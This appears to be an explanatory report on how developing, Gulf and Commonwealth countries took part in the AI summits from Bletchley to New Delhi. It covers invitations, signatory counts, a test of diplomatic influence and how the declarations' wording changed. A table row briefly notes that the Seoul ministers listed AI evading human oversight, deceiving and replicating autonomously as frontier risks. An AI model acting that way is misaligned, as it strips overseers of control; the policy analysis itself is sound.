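# Global South, Middle Eastern and Commonwealth countries in international AI safety diplomacy since 2023

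## The countries, the meetings and what would count as influence

AI safety diplomacy is negotiation between governments over the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and how to limit them. It takes place at summits, at the United Nations (UN) and in smaller groups of states. The first summit was held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, with 28 countries and the European Union (EU) present. Others followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Governments from Africa, Asia, the Middle East, Latin America and the Caribbean have hosted meetings, helped write the resulting texts and signed them. Most of these texts are declarations, which governments endorse politically but which are not legally binding.

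It is easier to record that a country attended such a meeting than to establish whether it changed anything, especially if the aim was to change how a company in California or Hangzhou behaves.

### Frontier AI and the governments with power over it

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines frontier AI as highly capable models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It also includes some narrower systems with harmful capabilities. The definition moves with the technology, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in late 2026. The governments at Bletchley worried about deliberate misuse and loss of human control, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They assigned developers a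 "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but did not take on a duty to enforce it.

Few organisations can build such models, partly because of the cost of compute, the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a database of notable models from the research group Epoch AI. In 2025 American institutions produced 50 of these models, Chinese institutions 30 and South Korean ones 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Companies working alone produced 87 of the year's 95 models, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. These figures are approximate, since Epoch AI picks the models by hand and a model with authors in two countries counts twice. "Notable" is also a looser category than "frontier", so the group of frontier developers is probably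 smaller still.

Outsiders know less about these models than they used to. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest systems. A government that wants to know what a model can do has to rely on the developer's cooperation or test the model itself.

An international text can therefore affect a frontier model in roughly two ways. The company may choose to follow it, or a government with legal power over the company may make it do so. The United States and China hold most of that power, and Chatham House, a London policy institute, sees little prospect of either accepting an enforceable agreement. The US government can regulate its companies at home but has preferred to shield them. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, which are the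 numbers a model learns in training and a developer's core asset.

Some other authorities also have power over developers. Stanford HAI dates the EU's obligations for providers of general-purpose models to August 2025, and a Californian law requiring large developers to disclose safety protocols and incident reports to September 2025. California has more legal power over OpenAI and Anthropic than most UN members do. The EU's power comes from its large market. The agreements other countries sign don't show whether they could use a large market, capital, minerals or a place in the chip supply chain in the same way.

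### Where the label "Global South" fits badly

The Global South is the usual name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. There is no official list, but *Classifications*, from the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), comes close. It counts every country in these regions as developing except Israel, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand, though each state decides for itself whether it is developed or developing. A more political definition is membership of the Group of 77, which developing countries founded in 1964 to negotiate jointly at the UN and which now has 134 members.

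Some authors prefer "Global Majority". *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) uses the term for countries in the same regions that have been socially and economically marginalised and whose people have been treated as racial minorities. This definition depends more on history than on present income, and the rich Gulf monarchies fit it awkwardly.

This table shows how differently the criteria classify six countries that matter in AI diplomacy. The income groups are the World Bank's for its 2026 fiscal year, when "high income" meant more than $13,935 per head. Six other countries changed group in the following update, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026).

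| Country | UNCTAD status | Income group | Group of 77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Developing | Upper-middle | On the group's list, but does not consider itself a member |
| Israel | Developed | High | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Developing | High | Yes |
| Singapore | Developing | High | Yes |
| Türkiye | Developing | Upper-middle | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Developing | High | Yes |

China is the hardest country to classify. It is a developing economy by UNCTAD's criteria, and Wikipedia's *Group of 77* notes its steady political and financial support for that group, which it declines to join. It is also one of the two countries that build most frontier models. Counting China's weight as Southern influence would confuse countries that want a say over the developers with a government that already has one. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates count as developing countries because of their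 region, though their incomes are high. Singapore is richer than most of Europe and runs its own model-testing programme. Türkiye is a middle-income country that has long belonged to rich countries' organisations, and Israel is a developed economy in a region that people often count as part of the South.

The totals depend on the label used. By UNCTAD's criteria, thirteen of the countries at Bletchley were developing economies, and five of those are in the table. Naming these countries individually is safer than including them in a total.

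The Commonwealth, an association of 56 independent countries, most of them once under British rule, also spans this divide. It has 21 members in Africa, 13 in the Caribbean and the Americas, 11 in the Pacific, 8 in Asia and 3 in Europe. More than half of its 2.7 billion people live in India, while Nauru has about 10,000. Its members include the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as well as Malawi, Mozambique and Sierra Leone, which the World Bank classifies as low-income. Leaders meet every two years, and all members have an equal say regardless of size or wealth, according to the Commonwealth's *Member countries*. The association brings some of the best-connected governments in AI diplomacy together with 33 small states, most of which had no part in it before 2023.

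### Before Bletchley

Until November 2023, governments discussed AI rules mainly in three places. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich, adopted five principles for trustworthy AI in 2019. The Global Partnership on AI, led by Canada and France, began work in 2020 with 15 members and aimed to connect research with policy. The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) started its Hiroshima process in May 2023 and produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Sengupta, 2026) discusses these alongside efforts that involved a wider range of countries. The G20, which includes Brazil, China, India and South Africa, endorsed the OECD's principles. In 2021, 193 states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics at UNESCO, the UN's agency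 for education, science and culture. In 2023, the BRICS group, named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, agreed to set up an AI study group.

Some Global South countries already belonged to the smaller forums. Adan, in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, counted Mexico, Türkiye, Colombia and Costa Rica in the OECD, and Mexico, Türkiye, Brazil, India and Senegal among the 29 members the Global Partnership then had. Writing shortly before the Bletchley summit, she took seriously three arguments for small forums. Fewer parties agree faster. Rules that start in a small group can spread, as the EU's data protection law did. And if a handful of countries host the leading developers, an agreement among them covers most of the risk.

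Adan countered that capabilities spread. One country that fails to stop the publication of a tool for designing biological weapons could undo the efforts of the rest, and governments excluded at the start may refuse to join later. She pointed to the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which large economies had pushed and which both faltered amid the mistrust of those left out. She also argued that exclusion gives rivals an opportunity, citing China's courting of developing countries, and that people who will live with the effects of AI should have a say in its rules.

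The claim about host countries is important, and the 2025 figures support it for now. Adan did not really dispute it. Her reply was about a later time, when many more states will have dangerous systems within reach. If she is right, an early seat is a sensible investment for everyone concerned, but it would still not be evidence that the country holding it has changed what a developer does today.

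The best-known measure of exclusion comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts whom the UN Secretary-General appointed in October 2023. The report counted which countries were party to seven initiatives outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles, a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul. Only the seven members of the G7 were party to all of them, and 118 of the UN's 193 members were party to none. Those 118 were 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of 23 in Eastern Europe. None belonged to the group of Western states.

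That count is out of date, because it stops before the Paris and New Delhi summits. Sengupta reports that 92 countries and international organisations backed the New Delhi declaration alone. The count was also strict, as the experts left out the UNESCO recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions on AI and gave no credit for membership of the African Union or the EU. More importantly, they counted endorsements, and a country could have endorsed all seven texts without changing any of their wording. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, found in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that India and the African Union had actively helped shape the results of the Paris summit, but that more than 100 countries still had no meaningful voice.

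### The main meetings, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Place | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit |
| May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit |
| September 2024 | New York | UN Summit of the Future |
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit |
| April 2025 | Kigali | Global AI Summit on Africa |
| July 2025 | Rio de Janeiro | BRICS Summit |
| July 2025 | Shanghai | World AI Conference |
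| February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit |
| July 2026 | Geneva | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

The AI summit series has been held at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and continues in Geneva in June 2027. Each host chooses whom to invite, while the UN Global Dialogue is open to every member state.

### Four levels of influence

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states still decide what goes on the agenda, what the text contains and how to carry it out, though many companies and civil society groups may take part. This division is a useful start, but for frontier AI it also needs to account for companies, because they would have to do much of the implementation.

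Influence on the *agenda* means getting governments to discuss a subject. The UN's advisory body named several subjects that major initiatives had neglected: training data, access to computing power, discrimination against marginalised groups, the use of AI in armed conflict, and capacity building. Capacity building means helping a country get the skills, computing power, data and institutions it needs to use, test and regulate AI.

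Influence on the *wording* means getting a clause into or out of the text. Small differences matter. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments "welcome" policies that "could help" developing countries build capacity, which doesn't oblige anyone to fund them.

Influence on *institutions* lasts longer because institutions have staff and a schedule. The main examples are the AI safety institutes, the UN Global Dialogue and the UN scientific panel. The institutes, whose names vary by country, are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence on AI for all UN member states.

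The fourth kind of influence is over the *conduct of frontier developers*. A developer might test a model differently, delay it, or tell a government something it would otherwise have kept to itself. A country doesn't need the other three kinds of influence to have this one. If it has a large market or a scarce input, it might change what developers do by threatening to withhold access, even if it has had no part in shaping a declaration. A country could also influence the agenda, wording and institutions without changing how developers behave.

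### A test of influence

Governments like to claim credit for a summit text, and hosts like to share it out. Three questions help to sort the claims:

1. Did the country ask for the result beforehand?
2. Was the result missing before?
3. Would it have happened without the country?

The claim holds if the answers are yes, yes and no.

In a hypothetical example, a summit declaration includes this clause: "Developers of frontier AI will report serious incidents within 30 days to every government in whose country they offer the model." Country A, a middle-income state, claims credit for the clause.

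Dates show whether a country asked for a clause before governments adopted it. Country A sent the host a written proposal in January, the host circulated a first draft in April, and governments adopted the final text in June. If the only evidence were a minister praising the clause in July, the claim of influence would fail.

Comparing the texts shows what was missing. Governments at Bletchley had already encouraged developers to be transparent about how they monitor harmful capabilities, and the April draft only repeated this. The June text added a deadline and a list of recipients. Country A can claim those two additions, but not the general idea of transparency.

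The third question is the hardest because nobody can rerun the summit without Country A. Suppose the EU had made the same proposal in February. With its large market and its own law, it might well have won the clause alone. But if the EU dropped the idea in May and Country A kept pressing, the claim that Country A had influence becomes plausible again. Successive drafts and accounts from other delegations' negotiators would help settle the matter. So would a similar text from a meeting that Country A did not attend. If the same sentence appears there, Country A was probably not needed.

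Suppose Country A passes. It has influenced the wording, and also the agenda if nobody had planned to discuss incident reports before January. It has not created an institution unless governments set up an office to receive the reports. Whether it has influenced developers' conduct will only be clear after a year, from the reports they send. Californian law already requires large developers to disclose incident reports, so a company that sends the same reports to Country A has barely changed its conduct. If the company reports incidents it would otherwise have kept quiet about, Country A has influenced the conduct of a frontier developer. If the company sends nothing, Country A's influence did not extend beyond the text.

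The test can undercount influence. When ten countries ask for a clause together and nine would have been enough, taking away any one of them changes nothing, so each fails the third question even though the group produced the result and deserves the credit. Quiet diplomacy also leaves few records, and a host may add a clause because it expects a demand that nobody ever makes aloud. A failed test therefore often means only that influence is unproven, not that there was none. For a country that kept a sentence out of a text, the questions become whether it objected beforehand, whether the sentence was in the draft, and whether the sentence would have survived if that country had stayed silent.

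## Who was invited, who signed and who hosted

Each host draws up its own guest list, so an invitation to an AI summit mainly shows what the host wanted. The number of endorsing countries rose from 28 at Bletchley Park to 90 in New Delhi, but the Global South's share of them fell in Paris before it rose in India. At Bletchley and in Seoul, a group of mostly rich governments also reached separate agreements in a smaller session.

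### A short guest list at Bletchley Park

Britain wanted a small meeting. In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government promised to gather "a small number of countries", along with academics, companies and civil society representatives, who had "already done thinking in this area". Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who helped plan the summit, said the venue was small and the organisers wanted a tight focus, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). He expected about 100 people, split roughly between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. About 150 representatives came, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

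Eight Global South governments signed the declaration: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda from Africa; India, Indonesia and the Philippines from Asia; and Brazil and Chile from Latin America. The Middle Eastern signatories were Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. China and Singapore also signed.

"Already done thinking" is a vague criterion and doesn't explain this list very well. Mexico is missing, although it belonged to both the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. The other missing G20 countries are Argentina, Russia and South Africa. No Caribbean, Pacific island or North African country took part. The multilateral organisations included the European Commission and the Council of Europe but not the African Union. The published lists don't show whether Britain did not invite these governments or some of them declined.

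The guest list was still changing in the last days before the summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees from 31 October, omits Chile, which signed the declaration. It includes New Zealand, which joined the declaration only a year later.

Two of the 46 academic and civil society guests on the same list came from the Global South: the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the National University of Córdoba in Argentina. Four others were from China, Singapore and the Emirates. Among about 40 industry guests, Rise Networks of Nigeria was the only one from the Global South. Nearly all the independent expertise therefore came from outside the eight countries whose ministers attended.

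The summit was still broad by G7 standards, and *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) called the presence of low- and middle-income countries remarkable. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), British ministers pointed out that the 28 signatories represented most of the world's population and economy. But India and China alone have about a third of the world's people, and 165 UN members did not take part.

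### The inner session and the two tiers of Seoul

On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group met to discuss safety testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it consisted of leaders from the EU and ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea), along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They planned to work together on testing the next generation of models and, where it was safe, to share results with other countries where a company would deploy a model. They would also "look to support" testing capacity in developing countries. Global South countries might therefore receive results and help under the plan, but they had no part in agreeing it.

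Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants on the second day, and China was missing from the group photograph. But The Japan Times (2023) reported that, according to the Chinese science ministry, its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a top-level ministerial meeting that day. Britain declined to explain. Official lists of participants are evidently an imperfect record of who attended.

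The division became formal in Seoul, where leaders adopted a declaration on 21 May 2024 and ministers adopted a separate statement on 22 May. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources republished, lists the same ten countries and the EU as the Bletchley testing session. The annex to the leaders' declaration, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), refers to that session as its starting point.

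The ministerial text had wider support. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) has ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU. Seventeen countries appear only in this second tier:

- From the Global South: Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda.
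- From the Middle East: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.
- From Europe and the Pacific: the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine.

No Global South country was in the leaders' tier, though it included Singapore, its only developing economy by UNCTAD's criteria. Income alone does not explain the division, since Switzerland and the Netherlands were also outside the leaders' tier. The ministers' tier had more countries, but the text on cooperation in safety science, which later contributed to the network of AI safety institutes, came from the leaders' tier.

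China, Brazil and Ireland signed at Bletchley but did not sign either Seoul text. China's absence mattered most because China ranks second in building advanced models.

### Longer lists in Paris and New Delhi

France hosted the third summit in February 2025, with India as co-chair. According to the final statement, participants came from over 100 countries. They included companies, researchers and civil society groups as well as governments, so the figure is not a count of delegations. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives a slightly lower figure of Australia and over 90 other countries.

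The signature lists for Paris differ too. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a list of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. HRD counted 64 signatories in all in *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. "About 60" is the safest description, and the Global South total could be off by a few countries.

The United States, which has the most frontier developers, and Britain, which started the summit series, refused to sign. The US government gave no immediate reason, Reuters reported, while a spokesperson for the British prime minister said that Britain would only join initiatives in its national interest. The British government also complained that the text said too little about global governance, according to HRD. France and India still won about twice as many signatures as Britain had at Bletchley.

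The endorsement totals for New Delhi differ because countries kept joining after the summit and some reports counted international organisations as countries. India announced 88 endorsements on 21 February 2026, as the summit ended. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, specified 86 countries and two organisations. The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency.

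Bangladesh then joined, so the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 names. Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The fullest list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), adds Colombia and has 92 names, 90 of which are countries.

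About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). If every endorsing country attended, roughly a quarter of the participants did not sign.

| Text | Countries attending | Countries endorsing | Organisations endorsing | Global South countries | Counted separately | Commonwealth members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 | 28 | EU | 8 (29%) | China, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Türkiye, UAE | 8 |
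| Seoul, leaders, 2024 | – | 10 | EU | 0 | Singapore | 4 |
| Seoul, ministers, 2024 | – | 27 | EU | 8 (30%) | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Türkiye, UAE | 9 |
| Paris, 2025 | Over 90 or over 100 | 58 | EU, African Union Commission | 15 (26%) | China, Singapore, UAE | 11 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | About 118 | 90 | EU, IFAD | 37 (41%) | China, Israel, Oman, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, UAE | 22 |

The percentages are shares of the endorsing countries and exclude organisations. The Bletchley row leaves out New Zealand's later signature, and the Paris row follows the Canadian list. The Global South column excludes the former Soviet republics of Central Asia, which authors classify differently. Including the four that signed in New Delhi would raise the total there to 41, or 46%.

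The dip in Paris occurred because most of the new signatories were European. Six EU members had signed at Bletchley, and all 27 signed in Paris. All 27 signed again in New Delhi, where the new signatories were mostly from the Global South, including Bolivia, Botswana, Fiji, Nepal and Tanzania. The number of Commonwealth signatories doubled between Paris and New Delhi, with small states such as Guyana, Maldives and Seychelles among the newcomers.

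Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda are the only Global South countries that signed at all four summits. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates did too. Other countries have signed less consistently. Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, signed at the first three summits but not in New Delhi. South Africa, Pakistan and Türkiye are also missing from the New Delhi list. The New Delhi text has the broadest support of the four, but only 12 of Africa's 54 states signed it.

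### What a host controls

A host chooses the title, themes, working groups and guests, and writes the first draft. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, judged that Britain had "considerable license" to shape an agenda around its own AI goals, and expected South Korea and France to have the same freedom.

Britain had held a Safety Summit and France an Action Summit, while India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. India organised the work around seven "chakras", or pillars: human capital, social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. Only trustworthiness is mainly about safety. The declaration opens with a Sanskrit principle, translated there as welfare and happiness for all. It also mentions several initiatives attached to the summit, such as a Charter for the Democratic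 Diffusion of AI and a shared collection of safety tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons.

Control of the draft probably matters most, because governments settle the text before the summit begins. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a version that the Council sent to EU delegations on 10 February 2026, nine days before the date on the declaration. That version has the placeholders "A", "B" and "C" instead of countries' names, and otherwise differs from the final text only in spelling and grammar. The timetable for the Paris summit was similar. The Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU delegations had the text "to be adopted" three days before that summit opened.

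Ministers who first read either text in the conference hall were too late to change it, so any country that wanted a clause had to approach the host's drafters weeks earlier. The Indian draft is marked "revised" on its cover page, so India had probably accepted some changes by then, but there is no public record of who asked for them. Invitations have therefore become a less important source of power as the series has grown. With 118 countries present, hardly any are excluded, and influence depends on seeing the draft early enough to object.

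The Indian initiatives do well on the test of influence. India wanted them, no earlier summit text contained them, and it's hard to imagine another host drafting a charter on democratic diffusion. The underlying idea was less new, since Paris had already launched a platform for public-interest AI, with projects on data, computing power and capacity building. India can claim credit for the particular initiatives, for their place in the text, and for putting access to AI at the centre of the agenda. It had this influence over the agenda and the wording because it was the host, and a country with the same wishes but no summit to run would have found it much harder to get.

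A host has less control over how governments respond. France could not make the United States or Britain sign. India got both to sign, but to a declaration with few demands. Governments only "take note" of most of its initiatives, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging them without endorsing them, and the declaration repeatedly describes them as voluntary. The low demands probably helped India get 90 countries to sign. A host also cannot make the next host continue its work.

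### Geneva, then the Emirates

Countries do not vote on who hosts. Britain announced after Bletchley that South Korea would co-host a smaller virtual summit within six months and that France would host the next in-person one. In New Delhi, the United Arab Emirates announced that it would co-chair the 2027 summit in Geneva with Switzerland and host its own in 2028, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). India had also co-chaired a summit the year before it hosted one, so co-chairing seems to have become a route to hosting.

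The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is the Swiss government's delegate for the summit.

Swiss ministers have raised hopes among smaller countries. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reported that President Guy Parmelin, speaking in New Delhi, urged smaller nations to "organise" to keep a few major powers from running AI governance, and said that the Geneva summit would focus on international law. In July 2026 his colleague Albert Rösti said that Switzerland wanted to stress developing countries' participation, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

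The official outline from August is more general. Its two priorities are using AI for prosperity "for all" and keeping its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. It does not mention international law or single out developing countries. It promises preparatory events open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. If Geneva follows the pattern of Paris and New Delhi, developing countries will have a better chance to shape the text at these events than at the summit in June.

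After Geneva, the next chair will be a rich Gulf monarchy that has signed at every summit so far. The published schedule lists no low- or middle-income host after India. The UN Global Dialogue will hold its second session in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments with small diplomatic services will have to choose which of the two to prepare for.

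### The case for many countries and the case for few

Adan had considered three reasons for starting with a small group of countries: it is faster, few countries host leading developers, and the group's rules can spread to others. For example, the OECD and the G20 discussed a global minimum tax rate among themselves, and more than 130 countries later joined the plan.

She argues for wide membership on grounds of compliance and legitimacy, and also because the way early agreements frame the problem can later put other countries off. If the founding texts are about stopping the spread of dangerous technology, for example, poorer countries may see them as a barrier to their own development.

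She also argues that officials and researchers from the Global South may notice risks that AI developers' home governments would miss if they met alone. Many Global South countries do work that AI companies depend on, such as collecting and labelling data, and some have faced problems that are rarer in rich countries.

The summits offer some evidence on both sides. In a single day, the small session at Bletchley produced a plan for testing models that the companies agreed to. The New Delhi summit, with nine times as many countries, produced a list of voluntary initiatives. But the hosts also had different priorities, and the US government had changed in the meantime. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris text and then signed in New Delhi alongside many more countries, so widening the group did not by itself drive the large powers away.

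The small group's membership also fit poorly with the argument for it. A group meant to bring together the countries where companies build the most capable models has to include China. China was not party to the testing plan, and Alibaba and Tencent, though guests at the summit, were not among its ten companies. Australia and Italy were included. Bringing allies together is useful, but it does not achieve that aim. The G7 also lacks China, although France invited AI executives to the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026, a step that Brookings called unprecedented.

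Once there are binding rules, the need for compliance is a strong argument for wide membership, but none of the four summits has produced any. So far, inviting many countries has built familiarity and perhaps goodwill for a binding agreement, which governments have not yet tried to write.

### A seat without a say

Before the Bletchley summit, critics said that inviting a government did not mean taking up its citizens' concerns. A post on the London School of Economics blog argued that Britain's focus on frontier risks would exclude concerns such as those in Chile and Kenya. Residents of Cerrillos, Chile, had campaigned against a Google data centre that they expected to use 169 litres of water per second during a severe drought. In Kenya, workers were labelling the data that companies use to train AI. Both countries attended the summit and signed its declaration, but the meeting's scope had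 already been fixed.

In the statement to the UK Parliament, the British organisers answered that attendees did discuss disinformation and the worsening of existing inequalities, disagreed about which risks should come first, and noted that work on frontier risks does not rule out work on present harms. The organisers also said that talks in the weeks before the summit had "allowed a range of voices to be heard" in shaping the main decisions. Britain announced £80 million, with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others, for responsible AI development in Africa.

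The statement gives few details of those talks, and it describes the feedback gathered before the summit as coming from "hundreds of UK stakeholders". It also attributes the agreement on testing models to an "unprecedented range of attendees", although no government from Africa, Latin America or the Middle East joined the agreement. The money for Africa may do a lot of good, but it does not resolve a complaint about who makes the decisions.

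Britain commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and planned an advisory panel for it with representatives from the countries at the two-day Bletchley summit. Attending therefore also gave countries such as Kenya and Chile a role in advising on the report after the summit ended.

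## How the wording of the declarations changed

At Bletchley Park, governments warned that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Ministers in Seoul went further on frontier risk, but almost all of this language abruptly disappeared in Paris. The declaration from the New Delhi summit, a little over two years after Bletchley, contained neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety".

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a shift from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi. This slightly overstates the starting point, because the Bletchley Declaration does not use the word "existential", and its strongest word is "catastrophic".

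### Nine subjects in four texts

This comparison uses the full texts published by the UK government, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the Prime Minister of Canada and the Embassy of India in Belgrade. For Seoul, it uses the ministers' statement because no Global South government signed the leaders' declaration.

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
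|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier risk | "Catastrophic" harm, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Severe risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons | Nothing | Nothing |
| Loss of control | Unintended problems of control and alignment with human intent | Evasion of human oversight, deception, autonomous replication | Nothing | Nothing |
| Testing | Safety tests by developers; metrics and tools for governments | Credible external evaluations; shared datasets and guidelines | "Audit", as one field for new projects | A shared collection of tools and benchmarks |
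| Developers' responsibility | "Particularly strong" | "Particular" | A note of earlier voluntary commitments | "Industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Capacity building | A welcome for policies that could help developing countries | A commitment to AI education, including capacity building | The "need and urgency" of helping developing countries; projects on a new platform | Skills and training, without the word "capacity" |
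| Access to compute | Nothing | "AI-related resources", mainly for small firms and researchers | "Compute", as one field for new projects | Affordable "AI resources" for all countries |
| Languages | Nothing | Linguistic diversity in testing and in building AI | Linguistic diversity, as a topic for "global reflection" | Nothing |
| Open models | Nothing | Nothing | A focus on open models, within national frameworks | Open-source applications, "where appropriate" |
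| National sovereignty | Room for different national approaches | Domestic frameworks apply | Countries' "ownership" of their transition strategies | Respect for "national sovereignty" and national laws |

The Seoul statement is the most demanding of the four. Ministers accepted a role in managing the risks of frontier models available in their countries, whether or not a local company had built them. That formally gave Kenya and Chile a role as well as the United States. But the ministers mentioned external evaluations only for models "developed in our jurisdictions", which in practice left out most of the Global South signatories. They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, "with the ambition of" having proposals ready before the Paris summit, which is the closest any government promise in the four texts comes to a deadline.

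The Paris text does not mention the thresholds. In it, governments commended the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and promised to keep addressing one risk, the threat to "information integrity". India, which had endorsed the Seoul plan, co-chaired the Paris summit, where the plan lapsed.

A sentence in the 2023 Bletchley declaration seems to reappear in altered form in the 2026 New Delhi declaration. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* points out that safety still played a part in New Delhi, and the declaration calls secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational". But a government could satisfy that wording by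 protecting a model against hackers, without testing whether the model evades human control.

### Counting the words

Each cell below gives the number of times a word occurs and, in brackets, the rate per 1,000 words.

| Word | Bletchley (about 1,135 words) | Seoul (about 1,771) | Paris (about 796) | New Delhi (about 891) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 18 (15.9) | 22 (12.4) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
| Safety | 12 (10.6) | 20 (11.3) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
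| Frontier | 8 (7.0) | 13 (7.3) | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 0 | 1 (0.6) | 0 | 6 (6.7) |
| Development | 5 (4.4) | 17 (9.6) | 8 (10.1) | 11 (12.3) |
| Capacity | 1 (0.9) | 2 (1.1) | 2 (2.5) | 0 |

The count covers the body of each text, without titles, headings or lists of signatories. It includes "risks" and compounds such as "risk-based" but leaves out related words like "safe", "accessible", "developing" and "capacities". The texts are short, so one more use of "risk" in the Paris text would have doubled its count.

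Counting words also misses differences in meaning, which matter most for "development". Four of the word's five uses at Bletchley refer to economic or sustainable development, compared with one of 17 in Seoul and one of 11 in New Delhi. In Seoul, ministers mostly meant building AI, and in one case building weapons. The other uses in New Delhi refer to things like workforce training, research and the development of AI systems. The row is therefore not evidence of a steady turn towards poorer countries' concerns, although it looks like one.

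The New Delhi declaration introduced the word "access" and dropped "inclusive", "sustainable", "human rights" and "governance", all of which appear in the Paris text. It also omits "developing countries", a term used in the declarations from all three earlier summits, although New Delhi was the only one of the four summits held in the Global South.

### Development at Bletchley, clause by clause

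The passages on development in the Bletchley Declaration are all voluntary, and most are addressed to nobody in particular.

- Governments welcome existing efforts to promote inclusive growth and sustainable development. This asks for no new action.
- They affirm the need to use AI "for good and for all", including in health, education, food security and climate work. No government or company has a task under this clause.
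- International collaboration "should endeavour" to involve a broad range of partners "as appropriate". Whoever organises the collaboration can decide how broad that is.
- Governments welcome policies that "could help" developing countries build capacity and close the development gap. No donor, sum or date follows.
- Countries may classify risks according to their "national circumstances". This is a permission, and useful to a government that does not want to copy European or American rules.

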